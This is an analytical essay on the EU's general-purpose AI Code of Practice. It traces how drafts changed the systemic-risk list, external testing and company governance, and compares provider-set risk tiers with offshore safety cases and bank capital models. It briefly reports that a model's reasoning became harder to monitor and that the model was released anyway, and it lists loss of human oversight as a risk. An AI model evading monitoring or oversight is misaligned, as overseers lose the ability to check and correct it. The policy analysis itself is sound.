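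### Fundamental rights and the list of risks

The list of compulsory risks shrank with each draft. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, counted six in the first draft: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which left five. That draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination and gave the example of models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people.

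The third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. A provider had to take up a risk from this second list only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and the provider could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it. Since tiers were compulsory only for the four risks still on the compulsory list, providers no longer had to define a level at which discrimination would be unacceptable.

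*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, reports strong criticism that the new wording put corporate interests ahead of human rights. It dates the demotion of discrimination to the second draft, but the text of that draft does not support this. The second draft did place other fundamental-rights risks, such as surveillance, on a list of "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this ranking contradicted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers fundamental rights.

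The chairs replied in the third draft that they took the removed risks seriously but had found other laws better suited to them. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. This argument is reasonable for discrimination, because the harm usually arises when an employer or a bank uses a model to make decisions, and the Act's high-risk rules cover many such uses. But legislators have since postponed those rules, so some of the protection the chairs relied on is not yet in force.

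The final text partly addressed the critics' concerns. Providers must now follow a structured process to identify further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* credits this to the drafters' response to feedback. Torchio and Goodger also welcome the change. Four risks remain compulsory for all providers, and discrimination is not one of them, so Torchio and Goodger overstate the change when they write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. They themselves ask for a future revision to add discrimination.

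### External evaluation and early warning

Outside testing caused one of the clearest splits between providers and other participants. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft already provided for it. In the feedback, some groups asked for stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. The chairs wrote in the second draft that providers in particular feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they could not release a model until an outsider had approved it.

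The chairs addressed this fear but kept the tests. Under the second draft, a provider needed outside assessors unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. It could disagree with the assessors' conclusions as long as it recorded the disagreement in its Model Report. The chairs made the report due only when the model went on sale, because providers worried that submitting it earlier would imply a need for approval. The provider would therefore still decide whether a risk was acceptable, though the assessors could inform its decision.

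The third draft made external assessment the rule for every identified risk, but exempted models that were demonstrably as safe as an existing one. The chairs tightened the exemptions partly because they worried about opening "a big loop-hole". In return, providers could reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets. They also got a grace period until November 2025 because many stakeholders thought there were too few qualified evaluators. The chairs removed the AI Office from the list of possible assessors after stakeholders objected, and said they had never meant to give the Office a necessary role before a model's release.

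The final Code kept the rule but slightly widened the exemption for older models. The third draft set the cut-off date for older reference models at 2 May 2025. The final text moved it to 10 July, which extended the exemption to models released in between, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

Providers were more successful in reducing what the AI Office would see before release. The second draft had providers review their Frameworks every six months and check, six months after each release, whether they had followed them. Many stakeholders, especially providers, complained of paperwork without a matching gain in safety. The chairs dropped the check on past conduct but kept a review tied to each new model. Within four weeks of notifying the Office about a model, the provider would have had to send it forecasts of the tier the model was expected to reach, any test results so far and plans for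 further assessment, followed by updates if serious risks arose during development.

The final Code omits this review, and Torchio and Goodger list its removal among the most notable changes. They warn that regulators may now learn of some new dangers too late. The Office still receives the Framework shortly before a first release, along with the provider's general forecasts. Under the third draft, it would have known the tier expected of a particular model during development, and could have questioned the provider's plans before the product was ready to sell.

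The third draft also reduced public access to signatories' documents. The second draft would have required signatories to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. In the third, the chairs limited this requirement to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, to align the text with the Act.

### Complaints about access, and the replies

Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured industry. According to Torchio and Goodger, the groups found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. The Commission lists the workshops in its own timetable. It had already defended them in March, saying that providers are the "main addressees" of the Code, that the workshops came on top of the meetings open to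 everyone, and that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions.

This defence has some merit. Providers know how long their tests take and which documents their engineers already keep, and the chairs could hardly have written workable rules without asking them. But the companies also had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and other participants had no comparable series of meetings in which to respond to the companies' arguments.

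The drafts offer some evidence of what the access achieved. The chairs' notes link several concessions directly to providers, including the timing of the Model Report and the cuts to Framework reviews. Other decisions went against providers' likely wishes. External evaluation stayed, the period for keeping records of serious incidents rose from 12 to 36 months, and the third draft had companies pay the experts and lay representatives who helped with evaluations. The case for undue influence is weaker for the tiers. The companies were already writing their own tiers in December 2024, and the chairs gave their own reason for dropping the shared scale. Providers may still have pressed for that change, but the notes do not document any pressure.

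Members of the European Parliament also protested in spring 2025, after the third draft moved fundamental rights to the optional list. Their complaint carried particular weight because Parliament had helped write the definition of systemic risk that the chairs were interpreting.

Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission in the last months. The experts said this had not been a problem before the third draft. The brief does not name them or say how many there were, but the published record fits their account, since four months passed between the third draft and the final text without another public draft. In that time the unacceptable tier, the early review of each model and the separate commitment on whistleblowers disappeared.

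The drafting also came under heavy outside pressure. Companies, especially foreign ones, repeatedly said they might not sign, and representatives of the US administration tried to influence the discussions. In late May, a press report that the Commission was considering a pause in the AI Act set off further speculation. It later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with technical standards.

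Companies found the governance rules too prescriptive and the reporting duties too heavy, and they argued that the Code should not add obligations to those in the Act. The chairs responded to the complaints about governance and reporting mostly by making cuts. The third draft let companies meet several governance rules by following existing international standards, and it replaced fixed six-monthly reassessments with updates when circumstances changed. Companies also complained that time was short. The chairs agreed, and wrote in both drafts that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation.

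Some participants were more positive. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, joined all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final Code. It called the effort to respond to feedback impressive and said it set a valuable precedent. Torchio and Goodger, who are much more critical of the result, also conclude that the Commission mostly handled the process skilfully.

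### Being heard and having a vote

The roughly 1,000 participants could comment on the text but not vote on it, and the chairs decided how to handle the comments. Member states had more formal influence through the AI Board, which took part in assessing the finished Code. Members of Parliament could question the chairs but could not amend or reject the text.

Providers did not have a vote either, but they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code is of little use to the AI Office if the leading companies reject it, so the drafters had good reason to ask what those companies would accept. Civil society organisations had nothing similar to withhold. This difference in bargaining power probably mattered more than the number of workshops, and the Commission could not have removed it by giving every group equal time with the chairs.

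The consultation does give grounds for confidence in the technical parts of the Code, because so many specialists read each draft that somebody was likely to notice an unworkable rule. The first draft, for example, required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for internal decisions. Respondents pointed out that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into a model's dangers before it began. The chairs dropped the rule and explained why.

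Such comments cannot settle how much catastrophic risk people in Europe should have to bear, because the organisations that answered the call were not a sample of the public. The AI Office chose the 13 experts for their expertise and independence. If the experts had set a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, critics could fairly have asked who had authorised them.

The chairs' decision to let each provider set its own risk tiers needs a mandate, just as setting the tiers themselves would have. That mandate comes partly from the AI Act, in which elected legislators provided for a code, and partly from the Commission and the member states, which approved the result. The consultation adds rather little, because the drafts invited comments on how companies should define their tiers and never offered a choice between a public limit and private ones.

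Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU legislation regulates how codes of practice are drafted, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. They recommend official rules on transparency and on the representation of different interests before the next code is drafted, and expect a review of this Code by 2027. In the third draft, the chairs suggested a full review every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten large-scale, irreversible harm. They also noted that signatories would have to sign any update, so providers would have the same leverage over a revised Code as they had over the first.

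## The case that the model joins expertise with accountability

Defenders of the Code accept that companies write their own risk tiers, but argue that no better arrangement is available, provided that the companies answer to a public authority for them. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, urged companies to sign because people in the field had helped to design the Code and it met their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Anthropic argued when it decided to sign that safety standards must stay flexible as the technology changes. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws,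 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices match the Code.

No single defender sets out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

1. Providers know their models better than anybody else does.
2. The science is too unsettled for legislators to fix numbers in law.
3. A company that must state its limits in advance, justify them and report to a regulator will find it hard to depart from them.
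4. A public authority can step in when a company sets or applies its limits badly.

### Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

The argument predates AI regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed "enforced self-regulation" as a middle path between trusting companies and imposing detailed rules on them. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and an agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then pays for its own inspectors, and government inspectors check that they are independent and tough. If the company breaks its approved rules, the state can prosecute it.

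The Code combines this approach with co-regulation, since each provider writes its own Framework but follows a common text.

Ayres and Braithwaite do not recommend enforced self-regulation for most circumstances, and they attach conditions to it. The agency may approve only rules that meet minimum standards set by the legislature, and public interest groups should be able to comment on the drafts. The company's compliance director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the internal inspectors, and failing to do so is a crime. The agency must also have harsher measures in reserve. The Code meets this last condition at least in part, because the Commission has enforcement powers. It does not provide for the others. The AI Office receives a Framework but does not approve it, and there is no public minimum standard for the risk tiers.

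In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed a related idea, "management-based regulation", in which a regulator requires companies to analyse and manage their own risks but does not prescribe a technology or a measured result. Food-safety law works this way when it requires a factory to identify the points where contamination could occur and set its own controls there. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach most useful where companies differ too much for one technical rule and where regulators cannot easily measure results. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

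Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the idea to AI, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, although a regulator could give an AI-assisted car brake the same test as any other brake. Much of their case relies on the differences between self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts job applicants. That argument is weaker here because the Code's risk tiers concern a handful of companies with rather similar products. The difficulty of measuring results is a better reason for using management-based regulation on the most advanced models.

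### The offshore safety case

The defenders' most favourable precedent is the safety regime for North Sea oil and gas platforms. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that official inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. In 1990 he recommended that operators analyse the dangers of their own installations and demonstrate to a regulator that those dangers were under control. Regulations issued in 1992 required this demonstration, called a safety case.

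In a safety case, an operator might work out how a gas leak could ignite, how long the crew's refuge would withstand the fire and how many people could die. It chooses its safeguards on that basis. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, then decides whether to accept the case. No accident on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha in 1988 has come close to its death toll. This is encouraging, but such disasters were already rare, so the record cannot prove that safety cases made the difference.

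A provider under the Code does much of the same work when it writes scenarios, estimates risks and justifies its conclusion, but the regulator's role is quite different.

| | Enforced self-regulation | UK offshore safety case | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the detailed rules | The company | The operator | The provider |
| Approval before the activity starts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public limit on risk | Minimum standards in law | Yes, in the regulator's guidance | None |
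| Outside voices | Public interest groups comment on the rules | Operators consult workers' safety representatives | External evaluators test most models |

British operators must reduce risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. HSE also treats a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as ordinarily unacceptable for any worker. The Code has no equivalent of either rule.

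The dangers also differ. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI models comparable to the decades of data engineers had on leaks and fires. An operator that neglects safety may lose its own platform and staff, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection with the provider. A provider also cannot take back copies of a model it has let the public download, whereas an operator can shut down a platform.

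A safety case can become a formality even with a regulator's approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A provider convinced that its model is harmless could likewise fill in a Framework as a formality.

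### Providers know their models best

A provider knows how it trained a model, can test versions of it without safeguards and can see how customers use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give evidence from the pharmaceutical industry that insiders make better inspectors. At one Australian subsidiary of an American company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. In another case, a medical director suspected that a scientist had run 10 trials of a drug and invented the results of the other 90. He could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used, which a government inspector could hardly have done without raising the alarm.

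Ayres and Braithwaite also identify the main weakness of relying on insiders, which is that companies may be more capable of regulating themselves without being more willing to do so. CSET similarly observes that AI companies' commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. It cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) accepts that regulators commonly draw on private expertise, but concludes that self-regulation alone probably won't be enough for the most advanced models.

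A provider's knowledge is also uneven. It may know exactly how well its model finds software flaws, but not how many criminal groups want to attack hospitals or how quickly hospitals can repair their systems. Intelligence agencies and hospital administrators know more about that. Providers' expertise is therefore a good reason to have them run the tests and propose the tiers, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should bear.

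### The science is too unsettled for fixed numbers in law

The Code's recitals describe finding the best methods for making models safe as "an evolving challenge". Coglianese and Crum argue that a fixed rule works only if the regulator knows in advance which actions and outcomes are right. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop developers from detecting the problem. A statutory limit on scores on a hacking test could fail similarly if models improved at real attacks the test did not cover.

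Ayres and Braithwaite also make an economic argument against uniform standards, which they take from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A company that cares only about cost compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected penalty for breaking it. Suppose a rule costs €10 million to obey, and a company that breaks it has a 20% chance of a €40 million fine. The expected fine is €8 million, so the company saves money by breaking the rule. If the regulator tightens the rule, the companies that obey become safer, but more companies stop obeying. Standards that vary with companies' costs can therefore protect the public better than one strict standard.

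This does little to justify the gap between the tiers of the two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Their models and customers were alike, so nothing suggests that caution would cost Birch more. The regulator could also raise the fine.

A more serious objection to the defenders' case is that an authority can limit an outcome without prescribing a method. HSE applies its figure of 1 in 1,000 to platforms of every design and leaves the engineering to the operators. An EU authority could likewise set a maximum yearly probability that a model enables a mass-casualty attack, and let each provider work out which capabilities would put a model over that limit.

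Defenders can reply that nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably, so the limit would favour the company with the most optimistic risk model. This has some force, but the same uncertainty affects a provider's own justification that its risks are acceptable. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully, which suggests more caution under uncertainty rather than more discretion. The state of the science is a convincing reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but a less convincing reason to have no public limit at all, since the Commission could set one in guidance and revise it.

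### Providers commit themselves in advance

A company that has written down a specific limit has less room to argue later. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with company accounts. Many countries require accounts to be "true and fair", and a company accused of misleading investors can usually find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. If the company had written precise rules for itself beforehand, a prosecutor would only have to show that it broke them. Similarly, lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI provider's safeguards were "appropriate". It would be much easier to show that a model had reached a risk tier the provider had defined, and that the provider had released it without the safeguards it had promised in its Framework.

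Writing the rules may also change how a company thinks about them. A senior executive at an international drug company told Braithwaite that if the company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. Under the Code, a provider cannot so easily leave it to the regulator to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, because the provider has to make that judgment itself and explain it.

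Yet a company that expects a regulator to take its promises seriously has a reason to promise less. Ayres and Braithwaite deal with this by having the agency return weak rules before they take effect, but the Code has no such step. Breaking a Framework is not itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had infringed the AI Act. Outsiders can apply only limited pressure because signatories publish summaries of their documents only under narrow conditions, which CSET regrets. An advance commitment is useful for restraining a company that is tempted to change its mind just before a release, but much less so for one that chose a lenient limit from the start.

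### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk and to describe the arrangement in its Framework, so the AI Office can see who is responsible for each. This is the defenders' best answer to critics who say that when a company sets limits under a public law, it becomes unclear who is to blame if the limits are wrong.

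| Responsibility | The task | Where the Code suggests placing it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Assist and check the risk work, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
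| Assurance | Tell the board whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

A provider that follows these suggestions, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

The arrangement closely resembles the "three lines of defense" used in corporate risk management. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes an AI company's version, in which the research team is the first line, a risk management team is the second, and internal audit is the third. The research team reports to the chief executive, while the other two report to the board or its committees. The board can therefore learn about a model's dangers from people other than those who want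 to release it.

Suppose Birch raised its cyber tier shortly before a release. If it had followed the Code's suggestions, the head of research would be responsible for managing the risk and the chief risk officer for checking the assessment. The head of audit would have to tell the board whether the process was adequate. After an accident, the Commission could ask each of them what they knew and what they did. Ayres and Braithwaite found that drug companies kept clear records of responsibility for internal use and confusing ones for outsiders. Commitment 8 makes it harder to confuse the regulator this way, because the company has to show it beforehand who is responsible for what.

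Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and suggests signs of one, including staff who feel able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against employees who warn the authorities. Outside assessors look for similar things. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include a well-resourced executive risk officer, an internal audit function, a board committee for risk and a strong risk culture, which may involve training and safety drills.

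The European Commission published its report on how to read Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have practical effect). It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what providers should do first.

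The principle of practical effect could matter a good deal. For example, a company might appoint a chief risk officer who has no staff and never sees the test results. Somebody would be responsible for monitoring on paper, but under a reading based on purpose, compliance would depend on whether that person could do the job. The report came out more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, so signatories had to make their first arrangements without it.

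Commitment 8 still leaves gaps. None of its four descriptions mentions the final decision to release a model, although the company must explain in its Model Report how it made that decision. The chief risk officer has no veto under the Code, and nobody has to tell the AI Office when management overrules that officer. Ayres and Braithwaite considered such a reporting duty the strongest way to make companies heed their own inspectors. The chairs recommended that the AI Office create a channel where whistleblowers can communicate anonymously, which would help if the officer or a colleague was willing to use it.

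Giving somebody a responsibility does not ensure that they carry it out. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car hit and killed a woman. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was. The human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

### A public authority can step in

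Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Defenders can point out that it has begun to use its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

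Ayres and Braithwaite explain why such powers can matter even when a regulator seldom uses the harshest of them. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and increasingly severe penalties above it. A regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the company does not cooperate. More severe penalties at the top make companies more likely to cooperate at the bottom. On this view, companies take a polite request from the AI Office seriously because both sides know that penalties could follow.

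But a regulator can move up the pyramid only if it can tell that a company has failed. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office judges companies against definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Birch, for example, kept its own rule, so the Office would have to show that the tier itself was inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that Birch had broken a public limit. The Office's capacity is also in dispute, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

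Public authority can also fail through capture. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive Regulation*, on his website, that companies' money will capture and corrupt regulation unless third parties take part. External evaluators partly fill that role under the Code, but the provider chooses them. The Code gives public interest groups no right to see a full Framework or to comment on it before it takes effect.

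The chairs described the Code as only one part of a wider regime. They also called for many more technical staff at the AI Office and continuing guidance on how to comply. Guidance could do the most to repair the defenders' argument, because it could give the Office a public minimum against which to judge a tier like Birch's.

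## The case that the model blurs responsibility

Critics of the Code see its lack of a publicly set minimum as a basic fault. They argue that how much risk the public should bear is a political choice that expertise cannot settle, and that the Code leaves it to the company that profits from releasing the model. Official endorsement then gives public authority to limits that no public body chose. After a disaster, the provider and the regulator could each deny responsibility, the provider because it followed the Code and the regulator because the provider set the limits.

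No single critic makes the whole argument. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) supplies most of the first two steps. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) provides the basis for the third, although it discusses the Commission's original proposal for the Act. Martino Lena comes closest to making the fourth. The argument would apply even to a Code drafted with perfect fairness, so it does not depend on complaints about companies' access to the drafting.

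### Why the level of risk is a political choice

Koessler and colleagues distinguish limits on what a model can do from "risk thresholds", which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. Whoever sets a risk threshold has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much safeguards may cost, and choose which way to err when the evidence is poor. Specialists can inform these decisions, but the decisions also depend on values, such as how much weight to give future generations.

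A Dutch nuclear rule shows how values enter a technical formula. It limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000, divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. If the rule divided by N instead, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times looser. An engineer can calculate whether a reactor meets the rule, but not whether squaring N is right, because the square reflects a particular aversion to large accidents.

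Laux and colleagues object that the AI Act proposal conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) summarises their view that trust also depends on the legitimacy of institutions, and that the public should participate more in judging risks. They criticised the proposal for leaving this judgement to AI developers. Their analysis predates the Code, but the criticism applies to it too, because the Code also has the developer decide whether a risk is acceptable.

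Public bodies also disagree on the right level, as defenders of the model can point out. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a British authority accepted a yearly probability of 1 in a million when setting limits for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority accepted 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The two rules cover different activities, but a 100,000-fold gap is hard to attribute to engineering alone. Such inconsistency is still a poor reason to leave the choice to companies, because citizens can at least find out which authority chose a public limit and press it to explain or change the figure.

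### Leaving the choice to the company that profits

CSET says providers have discretion over the risk they are willing "to impose on society". Economists call such a risk an externality because it falls mostly on people outside the transaction. Suppose a release would earn a company €500 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion. If the company can lose no more than its own value of €100 billion, its expected loss is only €100 million, so it still gains by releasing the model. Society as a whole loses unless customers benefit by more than €500 million beyond what they pay.

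Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set socially desirable limits. They also see a problem with the defenders' argument from advance commitment, because a limit set beforehand gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. As one remedy, they suggest splitting an estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps people acquire a pathogen and another how much it helps them release it.

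Martino Lena is more concerned with value judgements that look like technical methods. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI counts a refusal to perform a dangerous task as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, since it risks overstating the model's capabilities. OpenAI also reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended.

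Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may be defensible. She objects that the document does not distinguish them from technical decisions, and that the public has to rely on a company's good faith for work that regulators ought to do. Her first example also shows that a company does not always err in favour of its commercial interest.

Defenders can also cite Koessler and colleagues, who want companies to start setting risk thresholds while regulators explore the area. One of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, later became a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's rules on governance inside companies. A person can consistently believe that public bodies should eventually set the limits and that private limits are better than none until then. However, the Code does not say when that interim period should end.

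### When providers define best practice

Samwald and colleagues base their definition of "best practice" on what providers themselves accept as best, which supports the critics' case. If a provider relied on this definition, the AI Office would be judging that provider by its own opinion and that of its competitors. If the providers all regarded a weak test as the best available, any of them could cite that agreement as evidence that the test was appropriate.

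Courts faced a similar problem long before AI. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) was an American case about two barges lost in a storm while under tow by tugboats that had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tugboat owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. On this approach, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive.

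Shared practice can also be narrow. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) observes that emerging best practices in AI safety and security often leave out health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI took part in the drafting and pressed for the Code to cover all three. If the companies have no established way of measuring harm to fundamental rights, a standard based on their views gives the AI Office little basis for judging that harm.

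The circularity is real but partial. The AI Office can still argue that an accepted method does not work, and for some steps, such as model evaluations, the Code demands more than best practice. CSET also finds the chapter considerably more rigorous than companies' existing practice, which suggests the drafters did not simply copy it. These safeguards limit the circularity much less for risk tiers than for methods.

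### Older models as the measure of safety

The Code lets providers use older models as safe references, which raises a similar problem because some of those models never went through its acceptance process. If a new model is similar enough to a safe reference, the provider does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The public may therefore learn less about a model because it resembles one that the provider never had to justify under the Code.

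There is a reasonable argument for comparisons of this kind. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and evidence is thin, but a comparison between two models may still be meaningful. The rule also saves work when a company releases models of several sizes together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it has less to prove about a smaller model with similar safeguards. The speaker still calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

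A comparison can show that a new model is no worse than an old one, but not that the old one was acceptable. Capability could also drift upward gradually, because the Code disregards minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose a provider uses model A as the reference for model B, then B for C, and so on. If each model scores 2% higher than the last, the score after ten steps is about 22% above model A's. The Code does not expressly rule out such a chain, but each model in it would have to complete the assessment process, and the provider must allow for uncertainty and act on any other reasonable grounds for concern.

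The security rules go further by using other companies' models as a baseline. A provider does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the inferior model. But it means one company's decision to make a model downloadable can lower the security another company must provide.

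Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar effect when companies measure a model's added risk against what they expect competitors to release. Each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The safe-reference rule is narrower because the comparison is with existing models and the provider must know the reference model in detail.

### Banks' internal models under Basel II

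Banking offers the least encouraging precedent for letting companies assess their own risks under public rules. In 2004, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree international standards, published rules called Basel II. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Basel II let large banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, with further permission, how much the bank would then lose. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement, so a bank that estimated lower risks needed less capital and could earn a higher return on it.

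Basel II left fewer decisions to banks than the Code leaves to AI providers. Regulators wrote the formula and chose its level of protection, which was meant to cover a bank's losses in all but about one year in a thousand. They also had to approve a bank's models before it could use them. Under the Code, providers both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and they do not need approval for either.

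For a 2013 report, the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, companies and other banks. In the most extreme cases, differences between their estimates could move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to about 8% or 12%, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of that benchmark. The banks broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. In a separate exercise on trading, the capital needed for the same portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million.

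Such differences could be honest disagreements. But the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later found evidence in German loan data that banks using their own models systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. Critics fear something similar from AI providers, although banks estimate defaults often enough for researchers to check their figures against what happened.

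In 2017, the Basel Committee limited how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement by introducing a floor at 72.5% of the result under a standard method. For example, if the standard method gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to large companies and other banks, and abolished internal models for operational risks such as fraud.

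Defenders of the Code can point out that regulators restricted banks' internal models but did not abandon them. The 2013 study also attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets. There is also no standard method for calculating a floor for AI risk. These are fair reasons not to copy the 2017 reforms, but the AI Office could still copy the test that exposed the problem. It could give every provider the same description of an imaginary model and ask which safeguards that model would need. This would show a difference like the one between Alder and Birch even if nobody knew which safeguards were right.

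### Public authority for private limits

The Code's stated objectives include promoting the uptake of "trustworthy" AI. Laux and colleagues trace this aim to the Commission's 2020 White Paper, in which the Commission described lack of trust as a main factor holding back AI in Europe and wanted regulation to give citizens the confidence to use it. Critics can therefore argue that official endorsement is supposed to reassure people. The Commission has confirmed the Code as adequate, so a customer who reads that a company follows it may conclude that a public authority has judged the company's risks acceptable.

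The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code as a way of meeting the law's requirements but did not assess any provider's risk tiers, so it would be wrong to conclude that they endorsed those tiers. Defenders of the model can fairly say that the Commission should not be blamed for that misunderstanding. They could also point out that if the AI Office approved each Framework, as enforced self-regulation requires, its approval would give the tiers far more authority.

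Approval would also require the AI Office to give its reasons and answer for its decision. Currently, it receives a Framework and may say nothing. A provider could cite months of silence as a sign that the Office had no objection, even if nobody there had examined the tiers closely. This part of the critics' case would weaken if the Office stated publicly that receiving a Framework does not mean accepting it, and named any tiers it considered too permissive.

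### After a disaster

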